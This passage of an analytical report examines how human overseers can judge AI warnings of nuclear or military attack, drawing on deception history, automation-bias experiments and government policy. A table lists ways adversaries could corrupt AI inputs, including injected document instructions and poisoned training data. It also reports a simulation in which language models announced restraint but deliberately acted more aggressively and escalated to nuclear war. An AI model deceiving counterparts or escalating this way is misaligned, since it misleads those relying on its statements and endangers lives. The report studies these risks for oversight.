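The defender could also make a small attack less rewarding. If a spare command centre reduced the opponent's gain from 4 to 1, responding to about 14% of small alarms would be enough to deter the attack.

### The limited first blow

A country with thousands of warheads may depend on a few sites and links to detect an attack, decide what to do and pass on the order. An attacker that broke them might delay or prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) says that during the Cold War the US Air Force worried about nuclear attacks on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and command centres. Planners also had to consider the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion,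 which can damage electronics over a wide area. A single missile could produce such a pulse, so even a lone rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995 could not be assumed harmless.

The American nuclear warning system has few parts for an adversary to disable. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported that, once older systems retired, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. Russia was developing lasers to target the warning satellites, and Chinese strategists had advocated attacking such satellites in a conventional war. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines how vulnerable command and control would be after a limited nuclear strike.

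A limited first strike is still very risky, because the attacker could miss a backup link and surviving submarines might retaliate. An overseer can reasonably think such a strike unlikely, but not so unlikely that a display showing only a few missiles rules out an attack.

The overseer can learn more by asking where the missiles are going. Suppose 90% of real five-missile attacks would be aimed at command posts or radars, but only 5% of five-missile false alarms show such targets. Seeing those targets multiplies the odds of a real attack by 18, from 1:168 to about 1:9. But test software can show the same targets, as it did at NORAD in 1979.

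An attack on sensors also weakens the sensor cross-check. A satellite that went silent a minute before the alarm could be broken or under attack. During a cyberattack on command systems, the display might show no missiles. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that such operations could undermine deterrence in a nuclear crisis and make war more likely. States can usually display their nuclear weapons openly, because an opponent can do little to counter them. But a state that has secretly hacked its rival's command system can't reveal this without prompting the rival to fix it, so the rival may refuse to back down, believing that its own weapons still work.

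According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, a country whose command system is vulnerable to a first strike may feel compelled to protect its arsenal in ways that lead to an arms race or an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, especially during a crisis. Moving leaders and switching to backup communication links reduce the damage from a small attack without requiring anyone to decide quickly whether the attack is real. Letting local commanders launch on their own authority also protects against the loss of headquarters, but it removes a human check on false alarms.

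### Deception that confirms a belief

An opponent can also exploit the check without changing its attack, by giving overseers evidence for what they already expect it to do. Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that reinforcing a target's beliefs is far easier than changing them. People tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, so they explain away leaks about the real plan.

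Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies knew from intercepted German messages that Hitler expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais, and they built a deception plan around that belief. Calais was a sensible guess because it offers the shortest crossing from England. A German officer who checked reports of a Calais invasion by asking whether a rational enemy would land there would have found them convincing.

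Heuer explains why the sensible guess about an opponent's plan can be wrong even if the opponent is rational. Terrain, weather, supplies and the balance of forces often make one plan look best. If the defender can see this too, they prepare for that plan, and it loses much of its advantage. The opponent can then try to change the defender's expectations, or reinforce them and attack somewhere else. An attack that makes little sense to the defender may therefore be a good choice, because the defender is less likely to have prepared for it.

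A confirmed belief can be very hard to change. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. Heuer also describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received made-up scores. They still believed they were good or bad at the task after the researchers admitted the scores meant nothing. An overseer who learns that an image was forged should therefore recalculate the odds without it, rather than trust an impression the image helped create.

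### Teaching the target to ignore warnings

Heuer notes that an opponent might provoke several false alerts so that the defender doubts the next one. Egypt's repeated exercises before October 1973 had this effect on Israel.

Suppose a neighbour attacks once every fifty years on average and holds one large exercise a year, and that attacks and exercises begin with the same build-up. The odds that a build-up will end in an attack are 1 to 50. If the neighbour starts to hold four exercises a year, the odds fall to 1 to 200. So even if the overseer counts correctly, the neighbour can lower the odds by holding more harmless exercises.

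The new exercises are evidence too. If a neighbour planning a surprise attack were four times as likely to start holding exercises as one that was not, the exercises would raise the odds of an attack about fourfold, back to roughly 1 to 50. An overseer who only counts build-ups would miss this evidence. It also helps to look for preparations too expensive to repeat in every exercise, such as calling workers away from the harvest for a month.

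### How often does deception work?

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), the best-known historical study, covers more than a hundred military operations from the First World War to the 1960s. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always achieved surprise, even against victims who were skilled at deception themselves. Heuer likewise thinks the historical evidence shows that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes.

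Like the record of intelligence failures, these conclusions depend on which cases historians know about. A failed deception may leave little trace, especially if the target never noticed it. Suppose commanders try 100 deceptions and half work. If historians learn of 45 of the successes and 10 of the failures, deception will appear to work 82% of the time. Surprise can also have other causes, such as an inattentive defender, so some deceptions counted as successes may have made no difference.

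Selection may also have distorted estimates of how common deception is. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of operations, while earlier estimates were above 80%. The sample is small, and the percentages measure how often commanders used deception rather than how often it worked.

Neither figure gives an overseer the probability that a particular report is the product of deception.

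### The deception checklist

American military analysts learn a checklist with four sets of questions. Applied to the AI system's report that a neighbour will invade within five days, it might look like this:

| Part of the checklist | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would the opponent gain from deceiving us, and could it? | It wants concessions and knows when our satellites pass |
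| Past practice | Has it deceived others in this way before? | It staged a false mobilisation two years ago |
| Control of sources | Could it have planted or shaped the evidence? | Its officers know we read the messages about leave |
| Evaluation of evidence | Is the evidence sound, and does other evidence agree? | No fuel trains have moved towards the border |

The question about motive checks whether the deception itself is strategically plausible, so it can fail through mirror-imaging like any other plausibility check. Past practice works like a base rate, but an opponent that deceives well may appear to have no record of deception. The questions about sources cover how the evidence reached the analyst, which an adversary model does not. The analyst can also usefully ask them about their own list of warning signs, since an opponent may have influenced it by planting information about how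 it prepares for war.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion to the CIA primer warns that analysts too often leave deception to a separate, later review, and tells them to consider it while they assess the source, the information and its relevance. Its questions include whether the target knows about overhead imaging and whether a different type of intelligence supports the report.

An overseer can take suspicion too far. Heuer points out that deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look planned, when they may result from accidents or disobeyed orders. Almost any evidence can fit it, so it is nearly impossible to disprove. The CIA had this problem with Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector whose honesty it struggled to establish. An overseer should not become more suspicious because of evidence that deception and the truth would explain equally well.

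No one appears to have published a direct test of the checklist's accuracy. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsaesser developed a prototype process and partly automated tools for detecting deception with ACH, and applied them to the 1942 Battle of Midway. A single battle whose history is already known can illustrate the method, but can't show how often it would catch a deception or wrongly suspect one. The experiment on British analysts' use of ACH didn't measure how well it detects deception either, because the instructions ruled out lying by the detainee. Such gaps are common in intelligence work. At a National Academies discussion, Neil Thomason said he had found only six papers on ACH from a period that produced hundreds on eyewitness identification.

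### False or altered inputs to an AI system

An AI system gives an opponent more places to introduce a deception. The opponent can change what the sensors detect, the data they send, the text the system reads, or the examples it learns from.

| What the opponent manipulates | Possible effect | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, with decoys or camouflage | A false build-up, or a hidden real one | A sensor that works on a different principle |
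| Data on the way from the sensor to the AI | Vehicles added or removed | Comparison with the sensor's original recording |
| Messages and documents | A false account of the opponent's intentions | Evidence that the opponent did not expect anyone to see |
| Training examples | A blind spot for one kind of attack | Tests on examples from a separate, trusted source |

Some altered inputs would fool a person as well as an AI system. Others could mislead the AI system but look normal to a human, so an overseer who glanced at an altered image might wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with it. A language model may also treat words in a document as instructions instead of evidence. If several command posts use the same AI system, one false input can mislead all of them, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

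A strategic plausibility check could expose a crude fake, such as a report of an invasion by an army with no fuel. A careful deceiver would fit the false report to the neighbour's known aims, the season and the state of the negotiations, so the check will tend to miss plausible fakes. The deceiver might also be a third country that wants the other two to fight, in which case modelling the supposed attacker would not reveal the motive for the deception.

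An opponent could hide a real attack without making the AI system report anything strange, by supplying a dull explanation, such as a scheduled exercise, or by making the usual signs disappear. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they should be able to see if the attack were coming, and how likely they would be to see it.

### Why a good story still needs independent evidence

Suppose a satellite image of bridging equipment near the river would appear in 90% of invasions and 1% of other cases. Seeing one would multiply the odds of invasion by 90. Now suppose that when no invasion is coming, there is a 10% chance the opponent is faking one, and that a fake produces such an image 90% of the time. The image would then appear in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or 9.9%, of cases without an invasion, and seeing it would multiply the odds by about 9 instead of 90.

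An intercepted message about the bridges, with the same figures, would seem to confirm the image. How much it adds depends on whether the opponent could have faked both:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio in favour of an invasion |
|---|---|
| The image alone | about 9 |
| The image and a message, both open to the same deception | about 10 |
| The image and a message that the opponent could not have faked | about 820 |

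If the opponent controls both channels, the second adds almost no evidence, even if it agrees closely with the first. Heuer observes that people put more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount with some contradictions, which is one reason deceivers try to control as many channels as they can.

A second source is most valuable when the opponent doesn't know about it or can't reach it. A second AI system reading the same images would not meet this condition, and neither would an overseer's judgment that an invasion makes sense, since a deceiver would have chosen the story because it makes sense. The overseer also needs evidence that the neighbour did not arrange before accepting a reassuring report that the neighbour is only holding an exercise.

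## Can human overseers apply the check to AI output?

Overseers can probably apply the check to an AI system's report if they have days and can see the evidence behind it. In missile warning they have only minutes, and the software may not show them the evidence. Experiments show that people often change their minds when a machine's answer differs from theirs, even if that answer is a guess. No published trial appears to have tested the check on AI output.

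### Where governments use AI

Governments say little about AI in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that the public does not know how any given country uses it for any given task. American early-warning sensors already use some simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.

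A more ambitious system is still a proposal. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for bids from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) that closed in September 2026, describes software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports on missile and space threats. DIU wants new data to reach the operator within five seconds, ideally two, and wants the software to send its output straight to automated command systems.

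Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. But Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, thought it highly likely that this was already happening, and noted that the head of US Strategic Command had called AI "central" to modernising the American systems. By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as nuclear command, since an algorithm that filters radar tracks is part of the warning system but recommends nothing to a president.

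Outside nuclear command, officials are more open. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, the head of US Cyber Command told the Senate in April 2026 that many of the command's AI pilot projects already affect operations. The command is also investing in AI to detect and predict threats to military networks. Agahi reports that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war with Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would speed up such work further.

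Less is public about AI in intelligence summaries. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Shanahan describes trials of generative AI across American agencies and warns that its output could shape nuclear planning without anyone attributing it to a machine.

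### What governments have promised

The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France has endorsed similar wording. Britain promises to keep its weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

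These promises may not cover the judgment that an attack is under way. The American wording could cover it, because that judgment informs the president's decision, but the joint statement with China mentions only the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader would technically be a human in the loop, but would have no other information on which to judge the recommendation. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers.

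American law has the same gap. A policy statement in the 2025 defence act says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear decisions. That protects the last step, the launch, but a person could correctly carry out a launch ordered because of a false warning.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. But nuclear diplomacy is going badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still sees some chance of agreement on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps more than on other nuclear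 questions.

### What the overseer needs to see

An overseer needs to see an AI system's claims separately from its recommendation. Suppose a system advises a commander to destroy a missile launcher within ten minutes. The advice assumes that the launcher is real, that it belongs to the enemy and that its crew is about to fire. The commander can use a strategic plausibility check to test only the last of these, by asking why the enemy would fire now. If the screen shows just a ranked list of targets, the commander may never notice that the system has made a claim about the enemy's intentions.

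The overseer also needs the underlying evidence. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who can no longer check warnings against the raw sensor data because new machine-learning tools have made it inaccessible. The sergeant can still ask whether an attack makes sense, but cannot tell whether five missiles on the screen came from five radar tracks or one bad reading. DIU's call for bids addresses part of this problem by requiring transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from.

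Third, overseers need to know whether a warning already takes the political situation into account. DIU's proposed software would process intelligence reports alongside radar data, so its alarms might already reflect political tension. NORAD already assesses sensor data in light of current intelligence before passing a warning up, according to *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019). A president who then adjusts the odds for the political situation may count it twice, unless a label on the warning shows what information went into it.

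Labels on AI output matter most when a report has passed through several stages of work. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on an agency to observe and interpret the world for them. If the agency's analysts then delegate some of that work to AI, the decision-maker is two steps from the evidence and may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has been used in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

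### Minutes or days

According to Sankaran, a nuclear missile takes eight to 35 minutes to arrive, depending on its path. Falcone and colleagues explain that American planners, dividing up a 30-minute flight, allowed at least five minutes to launch missiles in return, which left at most 25 for detection, assessment, a call to the president and the president's decision. In their fictional scenario, a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning.

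Nobody can build an adversary model in two minutes, but most of the model does not depend on the alarm, so a warning centre could prepare that part in advance. Each shift might start with a short table, agreed with intelligence analysts, that estimates how often real attacks and false alarms would each appear as five, a hundred or a thousand missiles. The officer would then only have to find the right row. Analysts would need to revise the table when a crisis began or the opponent changed its forces, and an officer who relied on an outdated table would repeat Israel's mistake of 1973.

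Shanahan points out that in other cases leaders have days or weeks to deliberate. An overseer who receives an AI report that a neighbour will invade in five days can write down the neighbour's aims, order new satellite images and ask a colleague to work through the same evidence separately.

Commanders can create time pressure where the situation does not require it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses Israeli magazine reports about AI systems that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One source said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a proposed target, only to confirm that the target was male. Another said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The sources are anonymous, so their accounts are hard to verify. If they are accurate, reviewers had too little time to find reasons to reject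 a target, even though they had the authority to do so.

### Do people defer to the machine?

The best-known experiment on automation bias in national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an overseer worse at this task, although the experiment compared people who already differed in experience rather than training them.

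Later that year Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported two experiments with a simulated drone. Participants briefly saw images, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, roughly chance.

The participants in both experiments were mostly members of the public or students, and they judged pictures rather than an adversary's motives. A trained officer with a reason to doubt an attack might resist the machine's advice more firmly. But the officer would also be under far more stress, and Amoroso and colleagues note that operators can expect personal blame if they wrongly override a system, but can blame the system if they accept its bad advice.

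In later experiments, reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public how they would react to Russian nuclear threats, some of which an automated system would carry out. They measured whether automation makes a threat more credible, not whether people trust an automated warning, so the experiments do not settle the matter.

### Do explanations help?

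Seeing an AI system's reasons doesn't necessarily help people spot its mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people use AI help to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A fluent account of why a neighbour would invade could likewise make an overseer more likely to accept a wrong judgment, especially since one can think of a motive for almost any invasion.

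Some evidence supports making people think before they see an AI's answer. Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to either commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an answer and an explanation, but people liked them less.

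Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In the drone experiments, though, people dropped answers they had already given when the robot disagreed.

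A human seems to help most when they have information the AI lacks. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI to begin with, and worsen them where the AI was better. An overseer who knows about a private conversation with the neighbour's foreign minister has something to add, while just looking at the same images again probably adds nothing.

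These results suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested it in military warning. Before seeing the AI system's conclusion, the overseer would estimate how likely an attack was, using evidence the system did not have. They would then read the AI's claim and evidence, revise the estimate, and record why. Learning that the system had found fuel trains the overseer had not seen would be a good reason to revise, but the system's apparent confidence would be a poor one.

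### Human context or more time?

People who want humans to judge AI warnings often say humans supply context. Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military knowledge to tell whether a launch is a threat. Shanahan goes further, saying machines cannot replicate human common sense, causal reasoning and understanding of context.

Agahi's version is easier to defend, but it applies best to systems that receive only sensor data. Software that reads intelligence reports would have a lot of context, and the leading AI models of 2026 can discuss an opponent's aims at length. The overseer's advantage would then be knowing particular facts that nobody had given the system. In 1995 the useful fact was that Norway had announced a rocket launch, and a clerk who had read the notice could have supplied it.

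During the NORAD alarm of November 1979, officers exposed a simulated attack as an error by checking the sensor data, which reached them on separate lines and showed no launches. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses the alarm to argue for human context. It argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have accepted the attack as real, because a realistic test supplies everything a real attack would, so someone had to look beyond the sensor data. But an AI system connected to the separate lines could have detected the same conflict the officers did. Neither an AI system nor a person could have detected it from NORAD's processed display alone.

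Others expect AI to improve the warning itself. Saltini and colleagues expect software that combines several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. Agahi adds that it could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognise a failing sensor. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the hoped-for benefit as more time for leaders to consider a response. These are expectations rather than measured results. Su and colleagues warn that relying on AI could increase both false alarms and missed attacks.

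Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain any time. A system that is accurate on average can still make a rare mistake, and a mistake here could start a nuclear war, so someone has to verify each warning. If the AI reports an attack three minutes sooner but its report takes four minutes to verify, leaders have one minute less. But this comparison assumes that the older system's warnings needed no verification. If people had to spend three minutes checking those too, the new system would still give leaders two more minutes. The time gained depends on how much longer it takes to verify an AI report than one from the older system, and nobody has published that figure for missile warning.

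Faster warnings also help only if leaders use the extra minutes to think. A government could instead shorten its procedures to match the machine's speed, as the commanders in Gaza reportedly did.

### Arguing for restraint, or waiting for proof

Sankaran proposes instead that AI look for evidence during an alarm that no attack is happening, and present the case for restraint. Developers would train the algorithm on past false alarms. The proposal is meant to help people who feel unable to contradict a frightening display.

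If an algorithm always argues for restraint, an overseer can learn from its argument only if it makes a stronger case when the alarm is false. Suppose it finds a convincing innocent explanation in 60% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks. A convincing explanation would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by six. Developers could estimate the 60% figure from past false alarms, but they have no real nuclear attacks from which to estimate the 10% figure.

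One of Sankaran's examples also shows that restraint does not require disbelief. In 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear war. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The reports of Soviet activity were true, so an algorithm that argued they were false would have been wrong, even though restraint was the right response.

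The delayed strike that Falcone and colleagues support would also reduce the pressure, because while the government waited for proof, such as the impact of a weapon, an operator could keep checking a warning that had already reached the president. The longer a government can wait, the less it needs to rely on a judgment about the opponent's motives, because a nuclear explosion is much better evidence of an attack.

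Waiting is safer for some countries than for others. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike. A country with only a few exposed launchers might lose its ability to retaliate, so its leaders would have more reason to act on a warning and more need for a quick way to test it.

### What should happen when a report fails the check?

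When a report fails the check, an organisation can veto it, ask for more evidence, or pass it on to the decision-maker with a note explaining the doubt.

The earlier example helps to compare these uses. Of 1,000 reports of an attack, 10 were true, and 984 failed the check, including 4 of the true ones. Suppose more evidence would confirm 90% of the true reports that failed and 5% of the false reports that failed. Suppose also that taking precautions does one unit of harm when there is no attack, and failing to take them does a thousand units when there is one. Finally, suppose a decision-maker who receives notes takes precautions every time, because even a report that failed the check has odds of 1 to 245 of being true, well above the threshold of 1 to 1,000.

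| Use of a failed check | Real attacks missed | Precautions taken for false alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 4 | 10 | 4,010 |
| Demand for more evidence | 0.4 | 59 | 459, plus the searches |
| Note to the decision-maker | 0 | 990 | 990 |

With these figures, the veto is by far the worst option. Seeking more evidence is best if each of the 984 searches does less than about half a unit of harm, including any harm from the delay. The veto looks better when a missed attack does less harm. If a missed attack did only ten units of harm, none of the reports that failed the check would justify precautions, even after a search had confirmed them.

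In principle a note can never do worse than a veto, because a decision-maker can ignore every report that has a note attached. But a president who received hundreds of doubtful warnings would soon stop reading them. A note also has to be specific enough to use. A president who reads "this depends on our belief that the neighbour would not fight without reserves" knows what to ask about, but "analysts consider this implausible" could mean almost anything.

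A demand for more evidence needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if none arrives. If the default is to drop the report, the demand leads to rejection whenever the evidence fails to arrive, and an opponent can exploit this by jamming the second sensor. It would be safer to send the report upwards with a note at the deadline. In missile warning the deadline might be the next radar pass, and in the invasion example it could be two days.

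The case for a veto is stronger when it applies to an *action*. A government could refuse to launch nuclear weapons on a warning that failed the check, while still moving its leaders to shelters. This would not suppress the warning, and more evidence could still change the decision. But passing the check should not be enough to permit a launch, since the false warning of November 1979 would have passed.

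### No trial of the check itself

The published experiments are related to the check but do not test it. Horowitz and Kahn studied trust in a machine's advice but not reasoning about an opponent. Green tested predictions of what opponents would do, but his participants had no AI report to accept or reject. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes testing AI systems for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

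A direct trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could give analysts a set of AI reports about historical or invented crises, some true and some false, and randomly assign half the analysts to write an adversary model before judging each report. Some of the false reports should make strategic sense, and some of the true ones should describe attacks that look foolish, such as Hamas's in 2023. Otherwise analysts could score well just by assuming that opponents are sensible.

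The most important result would be how many *true* reports the check led analysts to reject. If analysts normally accepted 90% of true reports and the check reduced this to 80%, researchers would need about 200 independent judgments of true reports in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Twenty analysts could each judge ten true reports, but one person's judgments are not fully independent, so a real trial would need more people. Researchers could run the trial with unclassified material, first giving analysts two minutes and then two days.

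## Can an AI model supply the picture of the adversary?

A language model can describe an adversary in seconds, and may do it more thoroughly than any officer could during an alarm. But recent tests give little evidence that it can predict what a real government will do. Its answers can change with the wording of the question, and a second AI model may make the same mistakes. The Soviet Union once used a computer to assess how dangerous its opponent was, which made a doubtful assumption look scientific.

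### The Soviet computer model

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began running a program to warn of an American first strike. Its name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the program in detail. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015.

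VRYAN compared the overall power of the two countries. Its database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

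| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The program's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. But the board found no evidence that the program was linked to war plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

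The program's model of the adversary was a single assumption, that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. VRYAN measured superiority but did not test the assumption. A stagnating Soviet economy would lower the score whether or not the United States was planning an attack, so a low score alone was almost no evidence of a planned attack. The United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union, which was a reason to doubt the assumption. More data could make the score more precise but could not correct a mistake about American aims. The board suspected that the program appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

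### How fear fed the reports

In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was preparing for war. Operation RYaN, also known as VRYAN, then grew into a worldwide search for signs of an attack. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, calls it the largest peacetime intelligence-gathering operation in history. Officers had to watch American military and political preparations, as well as the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

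From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on VRYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

Suppose a station under this pressure sends an alarming report in 90% of fortnights when an attack is coming and in 80% when none is. Each report then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.125, and two independent reports multiply them by about 1.3. A reader in Moscow who believed that stations sent such reports in only 10% of quiet fortnights would multiply the odds by 81 after two reports. Moscow's fear would then produce reports that seemed to justify it. The review does not establish how many such reports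 entered the computer, so they may have mainly affected the people who read them.

The CIA (1997) concluded that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation, and that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting the intelligence. Jones cites a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked closely with the KGB and found his counterparts obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983.

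American analysts also had trouble imagining the other side. In two joint estimates in 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet claims to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought the evidence did not support such confidence. It warned against assuming that Soviet leaders knew the United States would not start a war just because Americans knew it.

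Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official at the time, came to believe that they saw the situation as very dangerous. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the agency's first analysis of the scare, still thought that the CIA knew Soviet military practice well enough to tell real war preparations from noise. Jones concludes that the fear and the propaganda were both real.

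The board wanted analysts to write out each major explanation in full, then estimate how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An overseer could ask a language model to do the same. One explanation should always be that the opponent is afraid of us.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Unlike VRYAN, a language model can discuss an opponent's motives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well three models could anticipate each other. Over 21 games and 329 total turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

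On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each one, giving 450 to the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 to all-out war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme.

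In the games without a deadline, the models' predictions were often fairly close:

| Model | Average error in points | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Expected too much restraint |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Expected too much aggression |

To judge these figures, one would also need the error of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

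Deadlines led to worse mistakes in predicting opponents. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all the ones it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won six of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, much as Israeli analysts had learned to expect harmless exercises from Egypt before 1973. In the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise only conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

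Some of the apparent failures were partly bad luck. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but the accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war, which ended the game. Gemini's prediction may therefore have been much closer to GPT-5.2's decision than to the outcome. Two of the tournament's three all-out wars came from accidents like this, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

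The models were also prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low. At medium levels of escalation, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70% of the time, and its private reasoning indicated that this was deliberate. GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, took the mismatch as a sign that Claude could not judge or control its own escalation.

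In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions available. An overseer who used these models as stand-ins for a government might conclude that leaders almost never back down, yet Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. The rules of the game may partly explain the models' choices, because they awarded territory to whichever side escalated further.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details. Newer models have since replaced the three tested. Above all, the models were predicting other language models or copies of themselves, and a model could do that well but still misjudge a president with a poorly informed inner circle.

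### The same question, asked five times

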